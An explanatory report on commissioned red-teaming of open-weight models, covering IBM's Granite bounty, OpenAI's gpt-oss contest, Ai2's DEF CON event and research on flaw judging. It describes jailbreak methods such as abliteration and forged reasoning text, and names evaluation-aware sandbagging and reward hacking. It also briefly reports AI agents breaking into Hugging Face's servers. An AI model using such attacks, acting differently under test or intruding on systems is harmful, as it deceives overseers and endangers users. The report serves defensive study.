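# Commissioned red-teaming of open-weight AI models: patching, disclosure and the developer's incentives

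## Open-weight models, outside testers and the parties involved

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some developers of these models pay outsiders to attack the models and report what fails. Security specialists call this red-teaming, after military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. When the developer pays for it, whether through a contract, a standing reward or a prize contest, it is called a commissioned engagement. The practice developed around ordinary software, where a company that hears of a fault can usually send its customers a repair. The developer of an open-weight model may have no way to repair the copies that people are running.

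### Weights and degrees of openness

Most of these models are large language models, which produce text piece by piece by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next. The weights are the billions of numbers used in that computation. Training sets their values, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that they determine how the model prioritises different parts of its input. Programmers can read source code and see roughly what it will do, but they cannot read weights this way. People therefore learn how a model behaves mainly by running it, and they rely more on testing than they would for ordinary software, which they can also check through code review.

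In an "open-weight" release, the developer publishes the model's weights and perhaps little else. A current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* ranked it first among open-weight models in late 2026.

"Open-source" should mean more than "open-weight". In software it means that anyone may inspect, change and redistribute the code, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, has written a version for AI that covers more than the weights. In everyday use the term is looser. As Özcan and colleagues point out, many releases labelled open-source leave out the training data or the full code, and people often mean only that the licence is permissive. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 model is open-source in this loose sense. Alibaba released it under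 the Apache License, a standard software licence, but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to the Japanese trade publication @IT, in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. "Fully open" has no settled meaning either. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) applies it to DeepSeek, which has not published its training data.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) defines a fully transparent model as one released with its weights, its training data and its pipeline, meaning the code and documentation for the whole training process. One of its examples is Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model. Zingg and colleagues argue that outsiders must still take a good deal about such a model on trust. Outsiders cannot confirm that the published data produced the published weights, because training the same model twice on the same data gives different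 weights, and few organisations could afford to retrain it.

### Behind an API, or on someone else's machine

A developer can offer a model through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests over the internet, or publish the weights for download. Many do both with the same model. With an API, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, so it can log requests, close accounts and put filters around the model. It can also replace the weights overnight, which changes the model for every customer, whether or not they notice. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude, its closed model, in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

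None of those measures reaches a downloaded copy, which can run without ever contacting the developer again. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that nobody can roll back a release of weights. The developer can slow the spread by stopping further downloads, or publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it, but many copies will never receive the fix.

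The same permanence is a large part of the appeal. Nobody can withdraw the model from a user who has the hardware to run it, as Zingg and colleagues note, and a business that has built a product on one version can rely on that version staying the same. Someone testing through an API can only send text and study the replies, and has to trust the provider that the model hasn't changed between tests. A tester who has the weights can look inside a fixed copy and retrain it. AISI considers that kind of access important for open-weight releases, since tests that only send prompts cannot measure what a model will do once somebody has modified it.

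### Safeguards, attacks and tests

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its style, knowledge or conduct. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples of the model declining certain requests, such as help with a weapon, until it declines similar ones by itself. It works by changing the model's weights, so more fine-tuning can undo it. According to AISI, a few dozen training examples can undo even the current methods designed to resist tampering, in minutes. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

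A guard model is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Developers sometimes publish one alongside their weights. Anyone who runs the main model can leave the guard model out, but it still protects against accidents and unskilled misuse, and it saves honest product builders from making their own.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to refuse, without changing its weights. People who have the weights can also edit the model so that it stops refusing altogether, which they call abliteration. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A search for the word on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, returned more than 8,000 entries.

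Developers describe a model's purpose, limits and test results in a document called a model card. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid report of a fault, usually with larger sums for more serious faults.

A benchmark tests every model on the same fixed set of tasks with the same marking scheme. Its scores allow comparison between models until the models become too good at the tasks for the scores to distinguish them. According to RedMonk, both open and closed models had effectively solved GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, within 16 months of GPT-3.5's attempt in December 2022. Red-teamers instead base each attempt on what the last one revealed, and they report particular failures with instructions for reproducing them. If a benchmark shows that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, a red-teamer examines the 2% it doesn't refuse and looks for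 rewordings that would raise that share to 60%. A red team that finds no failures has shown only that those people couldn't find any in the hours they had.

### Who is involved

A finding about an open-weight model passes between people with very different views of it.

| Party | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trained and released the model | Training data, internal test results, traffic on its own API; nothing on other people's machines | Its own API, the documentation, the next release |
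| Tester | The public weights; under contract, perhaps unreleased versions or internal results | Only a private copy |
| Bounty platform, a firm that runs reward schemes for developers | Incoming reports and the developer's replies | Submission rules, the sorting of reports, payment |
| Host, which runs the model on its servers and sells access | Its customers' traffic, as far as its privacy terms allow | The version on offer, the filters, who has an account |
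| Deployer, which runs the model in a product | Its own users' requests and complaints | The version, instructions, filters and, with the weights, any fine-tuning |
| Maker of a derivative (a modified copy) | The weights and its own training examples; rarely how people use the result | The weights themselves, safeguards included |
| Ordinary user | The product's replies, often without the model's name | Their own requests, and which product they use |
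| Person who never touches the model | Nothing, until a fraudulent message or some other harm arrives | Almost nothing directly; they can complain, sue or vote |
| Attacker | Everything public, including published findings | A private copy, without limit |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Alibaba, for example, trains Qwen and also uses it to draw customers to its own cloud. A deployer that rents a model from a separate host depends on that host for any change to the weights, and the host may be running them badly. The team behind the WeirdML benchmark warned in *How far behind are open models?* that faults at outside hosts can make an open model score worse than it should. A tester who sees odd behaviour on a hosted copy therefore has to establish whether the weights or the host's set-up caused it.

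Zingg and colleagues count several kinds of attacker besides the person who types a dangerous request: outsiders who plant malicious text where it will be collected as training data or who distribute a doctored copy of the model, insiders who tamper with training, and developers who release something other than what they advertise. A developer is unlikely to hire anyone to look for this last kind of attack.

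### The life of a finding

A commissioned engagement starts with a written scope that states which version of the model the testers may attack, which behaviour counts, and what they may do with the results. The testers then probe the model. They might find, for example, that it declines to write fraudulent bank messages in English but writes them readily in a less common language. They usually measure such a gap by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. This rate means little unless the testers also state what test they used and who, or what, judged the answers.

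Their report has to let a stranger reproduce the result, so it gives the exact version, settings, inputs and outputs. Someone at the developer or the bounty platform then triages the report by repeating the attack, checking whether anybody has reported it before, judging how serious it is and finding the cause. If the fault is in the weights, the developer can retrain the model and publish a new version. It might instead adjust a guard model, or simply add a warning to the model card. The testers then retest the repaired version with the original attack and variations on it. They should also check that the model will still help someone write an honest message to a bank in that language. Finally, the findings are published as a paper, a security notice or an entry in the model card, after whatever delay the parties have agreed.

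Many findings do not go through every step between report and publication. Mindgard spent about a week jailbreaking Kimi 2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, and obtained dangerous material on weapons and attacks. It alerted Moonshot, heard nothing back and published an account on its blog. Moonshot did not answer CBS News either. No contract set the scope of the work or required anyone to reply, and there was no sign that the steps between report and publication took place. Whatever Moonshot may have done privately, people who had already downloaded the model still had the version that Mindgard jailbroke.

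### Why the matter has grown

More people now depend on open-weight models. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some form, @IT reports. It also cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from 4.5% at the start of 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. The estimate covers only one service, and not every Chinese model is open-weight, but most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

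The models have also come close to the best closed ones. On the research organisation Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the leading open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch published that figure in May 2026; its estimate the previous October was around three months, according to its *Open-weight models* page. The gap is wider in hacking skill. The latest estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai and the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. Earlier in the year, AISI tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for previous open-weight models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2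 probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber when it came out, though well short of the strongest closed American models.

These numbers all depend heavily on the choice of test. The WeirdML team found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although badly run hosted copies may account for some of the difference. Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a widely used index from the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. It also projected that the lag might grow to nine months if export controls on chips and curbs on copying from closed models take hold.

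Open-weight models half a year behind the frontier are still very capable, and both defenders and attackers use them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigators, who turned to open-weight models instead. AISI worries that defenders now have less time to prepare for each new kind of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch reported an example at the end of October 2026. In its test, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

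## How a commissioned engagement is run

Before testing begins, the developer decides who can take part, what they can see and what it will pay for. These decisions limit what the testers can find. Most engagements take one of four forms: a contract with a testing firm, a bounty for invited researchers, a contest open to everyone, or a review by specialists in a particular danger.

### The four forms

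The developer hires a security firm to do a defined piece of work, often before the model's release. The firm's staff attack the model through a private API or with the unreleased weights. The firm charges an agreed fee whether or not it finds anything, and gives the developer a confidential report.

In an invited bounty, a platform such as HackerOne picks researchers from its members. The researchers work for themselves and earn money only for reports that the developer accepts as valid, new and within scope. Someone who spends two weeks on the model and finds nothing earns nothing, and neither, usually, does someone who reports a flaw a day after somebody else. Each report describes a single flaw, how to reproduce it and why it matters.

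Anyone who accepts the rules can enter an open contest. Entrants have a few weeks, and then judges rank their entries. Someone can therefore document a real flaw well and still win nothing because ten other entries were better. Public testing can also happen in person, as when attendees at the DEF CON hacker conference attacked the open model OLMo.

Expert probing relies more on knowledge of the danger than on skill at breaking software. The developer might ask virologists whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen. It might also ask another research group to check the developer's tests, as OpenAI did when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed its work on gpt-oss. Such experts may see internal results that participants in a bounty programme would not, and they give the developer a written judgement. Some charge a fee and others work unpaid.

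Developers also mix these forms. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes private bounty campaigns in which OpenAI has taken applications from researchers to look for biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both closed products. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, so a new jailbreak of one of its open-weight models would earn nothing there. The public bounty pays for problems such as hostile text hijacking an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools), if the researcher can reproduce the behaviour in at least half of attempts.

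### What testers can reach

The developer of a closed model can decide how much access each tester gets, from only a chat window to the weights. Once an open-weight model is released, every tester has the weights, but a contract can also provide an earlier version, training data or the developer's own test results.

After release, the main limit on a tester is what the developer will pay for. A bounty hunter can download IBM's Granite, a family of open-weight models for businesses, and attack it without a guard model, but IBM's bounty would not pay for the result.

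Testing how fine-tuning changes a model is expensive and easy to leave out of scope. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of open weights should include the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. OpenAI did this work itself before release, while it could still add safeguards. It fine-tuned private copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to make them as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and concluded that they did not reach its "High" risk level in either area.

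Testers also need to know which version of the model they have. In the *IBM Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, IBM says its watsonx service runs Granite at 16-bit precision, while Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, defaults to a 4-bit version. The 4-bit version stores each weight much less precisely, which saves memory but can change how the model behaves, so a jailbreak that fails on one version may work on the other.

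### Two firms under contract

IBM's 2025 answers to Stanford include a rare public account of contracted testing on an open-weight model family. IBM paid two security firms to red-team selected Granite models before release. Robust Intelligence, owned by Cisco, used an automated tool. HiddenLayer manually attacked Granite-vision, a version that handles images.

Automated and manual testing tend to find different things. An automated tool can send thousands of variations on known attacks and count how many succeed. A person can notice an odd reply that suggests a weakness and investigate it at length. This helps with images, where there are many places to hide an instruction. IBM did not say how long either firm worked, which kinds of harm they looked for or what it paid them.

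IBM also didn't say what the two firms found. According to Stanford CRFM, IBM wrote that it "has no control over the results" and that both firms deliver them directly to IBM. That may mean IBM cannot tell the firms what to conclude, but it doesn't commit anyone to publishing the conclusions. IBM reported no findings or resulting changes in its answers or on its public pages about Granite's safety. CRFM still gave IBM full marks on this item, which requires only the testers' names, the terms and any payments.

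A finding can do the most good at this stage, because IBM can still retrain the model or postpone the release. IBM sends weights to its launch partners about a week before release, so a contractor who wants to change the released version needs to report before they go out. To be released, a model has to average at least 0.8 across seven kinds of harm on AttaQ, a benchmark from IBM's own researchers. Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on each. IBM's answers contain no similar rule for a contractor's findings.

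### IBM's Granite bounty

IBM already had a channel for outsiders to report security problems, as well as harmful replies from Granite. But anyone filing a report had to be using an IBM product according to its terms, which ruled out deliberate attacks, so someone who had jailbroken Granite had nowhere to claim a reward. In 2025 IBM hired HackerOne to run a bounty specifically for Granite, with up to $100,000 in total payouts over the first year.

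Researchers invited by HackerOne attack Granite in a set-up that resembles a business installation, with IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian, switched on. IBM planned to start by paying for any harmful reply that gets past Guardian, then to run campaigns on particular risks or less common attacks. It also planned to exclude attacks that researchers report often, to get more varied reports. HackerOne describes the scope as flaws in either the model or its guard.

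IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* explains why the Guardian guardrail stays on during testing. IBM advises businesses to run Granite with guardrails and wants to know where that setup fails. It sees little use in a jailbreak that works on the model alone if Guardian would have stopped it. This is sensible for IBM's paying customers, because they run the two together and an attack that gets past both could be used against them.

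Many other people run Granite without Guardian. IBM publishes both models under a permissive licence, and its largest download channels are Hugging Face, Ollama and LM Studio, where users can download Granite without Guardian. Suppose researchers find 100 ways to jailbreak Granite and Guardian blocks 95 of them. The bounty pays only for the other five, so IBM may never hear of the 95 that still work on Granite alone. The published scope does not mention fine-tuned copies either, or Granite paired with another company's guard model. And because the bounty is for harmful replies that get through, a researcher has no reason to report that Guardian is blocking a nurse's ordinary question about dosage.

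IBM Research says attacks on Granite and Guardian together succeed only 0.03% of the time on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests. It gives no matching figure for Granite alone, so the result doesn't show how well the model resists attacks without Guardian. HarmBench is also a fixed benchmark, so even with a score that low, IBM has good reason to pay people who adapt their attacks.

IBM handles safety during fine-tuning, using "synthetic data" generated from the reports. For example, if a researcher shows that Granite gives dangerous advice when the request is disguised as a story, IBM can have another model write hundreds of similar requests, pair each with the desired reply, and train the next Granite on them. One report can then protect against a family of attacks if the examples are varied enough. If they all resemble the original, the next model may learn to refuse little besides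 that story.

Bounty reports are more useful to IBM than they would be to a company that monitors its users' conversations. IBM told Stanford that it has no usage data for Granite from any channel, including its own watsonx service, whose terms prohibit this. It therefore cannot search user conversations for jailbreaks that customers have found by accident, and has to pay people to look for them.

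The $100,000 is a maximum, and IBM may have paid out much less. SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* reports that the average active programme on HackerOne paid almost $42,000 in a year, less than half of IBM's maximum. The 100 largest programmes paid $51 million in total, or about $510,000 each, roughly five times IBM's maximum.

IBM has kept the bounty going at the same level. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* mentioned it when that version came out, and IBM's *IA fiable*, a French-language page on Granite's safety, advertises it alongside "red-teaming sprints" that simulate real attacks. IBM does not appear to have published the number of valid reports, the total paid or the changes to Granite that resulted from them. Later Granite models may well be safer because of the bounty, but outsiders cannot separate its effect from everything else IBM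 changed between versions.

### OpenAI's contest on gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 and opened a public contest on the smaller one the same day. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Infosecurity Magazine noted that gpt-oss-20b runs on most desktops and laptops with 16GB of memory, so entrants did not need a laboratory's computers.

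Teams in the contest had 21 days to prepare an entry, which could describe up to five separate flaws. According to Turkmenportal, teams could have up to five members and submit one entry each, and ten winning teams would each receive $50,000. A panel from OpenAI and other leading laboratories chose the winners. The contest listing, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, asked for a reproducible report on each flaw, the findings as data files, and an account of how the team had worked, including its tools and lessons learned. Teams could also include a notebook of code that reran the attack.

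OpenAI wanted flaws that nobody had reported. Its areas of interest included deception, misuse of tools, reward hacking (scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose) and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than the model can). These flaws are harder to find than rude replies, and OpenAI argued that thousands of independent people would try approaches its own staff had not thought of.

MCML, a German research centre with a team in the top 20, reports in *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) that the challenge drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. Prize money therefore came to at most about $830 per entry, and each entry could document up to five flaws. A security firm would charge far more for that much labour. Entrants made up the difference with unpaid work, since fewer than one entry in 50 could win.

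Holistic AI (2025), a company that sells AI oversight tools, won a $50,000 prize with University College London. Its team compared attacks on gpt-oss-20b alone with attacks on the model acting as an agent. According to the company's own press release, the agent tests exposed weaknesses that the other tests could not. The comparison is still useful to anyone building an agent on the model. MCML's team examined models that reason about safety rules before answering, and found systematic ways around that reasoning.

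The contestant ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, describes a closing symposium where fifteen teams that had won prizes or honourable mentions presented their work. ndurner's favourite project was by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., who got past the model's safeguards with text written to look like the model's own thoughts about policy. To investigate why this worked, they used the weights to train software that could tell from the model's internal activity whether the model was reading the user's words or its own. The software classed the forged passages with the model's own reasoning. This check would have been impossible through an ordinary API, which doesn't expose that internal activity. The weakness also affected o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, so testing the open model taught OpenAI about a flaw in a product it could still repair.

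ndurner's own entry received an honourable mention. The jury singled out its work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", according to ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*. A model that behaves differently when it seems to be under test is a problem for every form of engagement, because the testers may be measuring conduct that ordinary users never see.

Ye and Jasmine C.'s write-up on Kaggle includes code and clear steps for the analysis, so a rival developer can try it on its own model, and an attacker can use it too.

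Two days after the launch, Jen Weedon criticised the contest's design in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025). She welcomed the invitation to outsiders but objected to the emphasis on novelty. OpenAI had not made clear which flaws it already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. She also thought the search for exotic failures drew attention from harms already happening, such as sexual abuse material and misinformation, and from known weaknesses such as poor performance in some languages.

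OpenAI's own figures support her point about languages. In the model card, gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting scores 81.2% in Spanish on a translated knowledge test and 50.1% in Yoruba. The test measures knowledge rather than safety, but a gap that wide is a reason to check whether the safeguards weaken in Yoruba too. The novelty rule still has some merit, because the judges had more than 600 entries to read and could not have spent their time on jailbreaks already widely known online. But the rule also means that nobody wins a prize for reporting a well-known flaw, even if it hasn't been fixed.

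Weedon also asked OpenAI to say which findings it acted on and why, and whether they led to "meaningful changes or merely documentation". Someone who downloaded gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 has no documented replacement that fixes what the winners found. OpenAI's page on Hugging Face lists the two original gpt-oss models and two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which it calls safety reasoning models built upon gpt-oss. It lists no revised version of gpt-oss-20b and doesn't connect the safeguard models to the contest. OpenAI may have used the findings in training later models, where they could do a lot of good.

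### How the forms compare

No developer has published results that would allow a direct comparison, so the last column below is a judgement from how each form works.

| Form | Cost to the developer | Coverage | Secrecy | Likelihood of leading to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted test | Agreed fee, seldom public; little sorting of reports | A small team or a tool, on the versions and harms in the contract | High; the developer usually decides what comes out | High before release, if the developer allows time; much lower after |
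| Invited bounty | Payment per valid report up to a ceiling, plus the platform and staff to check reports | More varied attackers over a longer period, within a narrow scope | High at first; researchers may publish later if the terms allow | Moderate; reports can go into training the next version |
| Open contest | Fixed prize fund plus judging | The widest range of people and ideas, for a few weeks; favours the novel | Low where entries are public | Low for the released version; better for later models |
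| Expert probing | Fees or none, plus staff time to arrange access | Deep on one danger, with little on anything else | Varies with the agreement | High if the experts report before the decision to release |

When flaws are easy to find, reports can overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards research on shared open-source software, used to put 80% of its money into finding flaws and 20% into fixing them. It stopped taking submissions in March 2026. Its organisers said AI tools were making discovery faster and broader, and cited the balance between new findings and the capacity to fix them. GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

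Model developers can also receive more reports than they can handle, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can run at home and attack in bulk without an account that could be suspended. Limiting testing to invited professionals keeps the number of reports manageable, but it excludes unknown people, such as students, who might find flaws the professionals miss.

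## What counts as a flaw, and who decides

Testers get paid and developers make repairs only when a reviewer agrees that a report describes a flaw. Reviewers of language models have far less practice at making this judgment than reviewers of ordinary software, who have decades of it. They also often work for the developer and judge the model against the developer's own description of it.

### Vulnerabilities, bad outputs and flaws

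A software vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker do something the owner has not allowed, such as read another customer's files. A bug is any mistake in the program, and many bugs are no use to an attacker. A researcher can usually prove that a vulnerability exists by exploiting it once, because the same steps will work again until somebody changes the code.

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. A single bad output therefore shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens or whether similar requests cause it too. A systematic flaw is a pattern of such failures. For example, getting one child's dose of paracetamol wrong is an error, but a model has a flaw if it gets a third of children's doses wrong and its developer recommends it to pharmacies.

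*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". It discusses two cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing precedents that a language model had invented. The inventions harmed the clients and the courts, but "vulnerability" is the wrong word because nobody had attacked the model. To call them a flaw, someone would have to show that they went beyond the failures the developer had told users to expect.

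A tester needs the developer's statement of what the model is for. Without one, the tester can show that the model gives poor legal advice but not that this departs from what the developer intended. Benchmark scores can't replace that statement, because a score of 70% on a law exam doesn't show whether the developer considers the model fit to advise a tenant. In practice the model card serves as the standard, which gives the developer some control over how many flaws its model can have, because each claim it makes there is one a tester could disprove.

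### The OLMo event at DEF CON

In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, publicly tried out this way of judging flaws. It invited attendees of the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas to attack its open language model, OLMo. The model card for the event described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, and its guard model, WildGuard, as a barrier to harmful uses. The organisers deliberately made these claims unachievable so that the hackers would have plenty to disprove.

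Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The judges, from Ai2 and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, asked whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model card. Volunteers helped participants argue their case. The organisers' software logged every prompt and reply, so nobody could report ten failures and hide the 500 attempts that had found none.

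The judges sent most reports back at the first check. The most common problem was that a report gave only one example of a known kind of failure. This frustrated participants used to ordinary security work, where one example is often enough. During the first day, the judges therefore introduced two payment levels, $50 for a single interesting prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure.

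Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks, each of which earned $50. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks. After that, participants had to use jailbreaks to demonstrate a general failure and compete for $500 awards. One security engineer, who had relied heavily on jailbreaks, was annoyed by the change but kept talking to the judges and learned to demonstrate general failures. He won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus, and earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that developers keep some reward for single examples but limit how many they buy.

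While reading the reports, the judges also discovered that the event's set-up was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than inserting a fixed refusal, and this made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see how the two models were connected. Since the great majority of reports concerned the filtering of harmful content, many of the results partly reflected this connection. Someone who downloads both models might connect them differently and get different results, so flaw reports on an open-weight model and its developer's safety claims both have to describe the whole system under test.

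Another participant, a policy researcher, relied on the model card, which could be read as endorsing legal advice. Another Ai2 document ruled out that use, but participants had not seen it. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. Ai2 responded by adding legal advice to the uses the card excludes.

The revised card helps a law firm that reads it before choosing a model, but not a tenant using an app whose maker never read it, because OLMo itself had not changed. The same answer that counted as a flaw before the card was edited was out of scope afterwards. McGregor and colleagues call this approach denylisting, in which the developer permits all uses and then rules out those that testers show to be unsafe. Under the alternative, allowlisting, the developer names only the uses it has evidence are safe, as safety engineers do in other fields. McGregor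 and colleagues expect the best approach to combine the two. Allowlisting would give users better information, but it would leave testers with fewer claims to disprove.

The only documented changes Ai2 made as a result of the event were to the model card. McGregor and colleagues wrote that the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard would benefit from the reports, which included jailbreaks that the safety programme had not accounted for.

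### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The judges wanted patterns, but a failure can be rare and still matter. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 50, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The attacker therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

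| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Someone with a downloaded model can make 500 attempts overnight, so a rule that ignores rare failures can miss ones that an attacker could easily use. OpenAI requires an agent hijack to work in at least half of attempts, which spares reviewers a lot of flukes but excludes a hijack that works 2% of the time.

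The formula also shows how much testing it takes to rule a failure out. A tester who makes 50 attempts has a 36% chance of missing a failure that occurs 2% of the time, and needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same applies to retesting a model after a fix.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Imagine two models that each have an attack success rate of 2% on a test set of dangerous requests. The first has a 2% chance of complying with any request on any attempt, so an attacker who keeps repeating a request will probably succeed eventually. The second always complies with two requests in every hundred and never with the rest, so repeating a refused request never works. To distinguish them, a tester has to repeat each request many times and report the results for each one separately.

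### Who judges a success

All of this assumes everyone can agree on when an attack has succeeded. At DEF CON, the judges often had to decide whether an output was harmful. The answer could depend on why a user wanted the information, or on the country, since what is illegal in one place may be celebrated in another.

Researchers usually rely on software to determine what counts as a flaw. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model used as a judge.

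To find out how much this matters, the team gave the same outputs to eight automated judges. The outputs came from putting 520 harmful requests to two open-weight models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, using two attacks: one altered the prompts, and the other edited the models to stop them refusing. One researcher also marked all 1,040 replies to the altered prompts by hand and counted 4.2% of Llama-2's and 5.0% of Llama-3's as successful attacks. The automated judges' figures for the same replies ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

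The judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of them obvious failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes the researcher had found, so they disagreed on most of the replies that mattered. In one disputed reply, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody.

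The choice of judge could change which model looked safer. The classifier from HarmBench, the benchmark IBM cites for Granite, gave a success rate of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, because it missed many of Llama-3's fake news stories and reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The cutoff for success also affected the results. When one judge scored replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only 5s did.

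Wan and colleagues used English requests from one dataset and two fairly old models, and a single person did the marking, so their percentages may not apply elsewhere. But some of their results held with all eight judges, including that editing the models worked better than altering the prompts, by at least 58 percentage points. A large difference between attacks can survive a poor choice of judge, but a developer that reports a fall from 5% to 3% after a patch has shown very little unless it names the judge and the cutoff. Wan and colleagues recommend publishing both, and checking the judge against a small sample marked by people with relevant expertise.

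### What testers are told to look for

A developer also influences the results by telling testers what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collected 228 examples of earlier red-teaming work and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others listed detailed categories of harm.

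The team then took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. They gave each version to the same AI attacker, which wrote 100 attacks from it and tried them on five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Instructions that defined harm succeeded less often (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). Short and long instructions both succeeded more often than medium-length ones. Against GLM-5.2, instructions that asked for "physical harm" in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but those that named loss of life or a particular poison succeeded only about 5% of the time, probably because the specific wording triggered the model's safeguards. The kind of harm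 named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as which model was attacked.

Feffer and colleagues tested AI attackers and relied on one AI judge, so people might respond differently. The findings on examples and definitions are also weaker than they look, because each appeared in particular templates that differed in other ways, and five templates are too few to separate the causes. However, the team found the same main patterns when it repeated the work with a stronger attacker.

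The finding about coverage is the most important one for commissioned testing. If a developer's instructions don't mention self-harm, a lack of self-harm findings in the report is very weak evidence about the model. The DEF CON organisers gave almost no direction, and most of the hackers tried to get past the safeguards, as hackers usually do. The one who asked about legal advice had a background in policy. Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish their instructions along with their results, or at least describe the instructions where the exact wording could help attackers.

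### More reports than anyone can check

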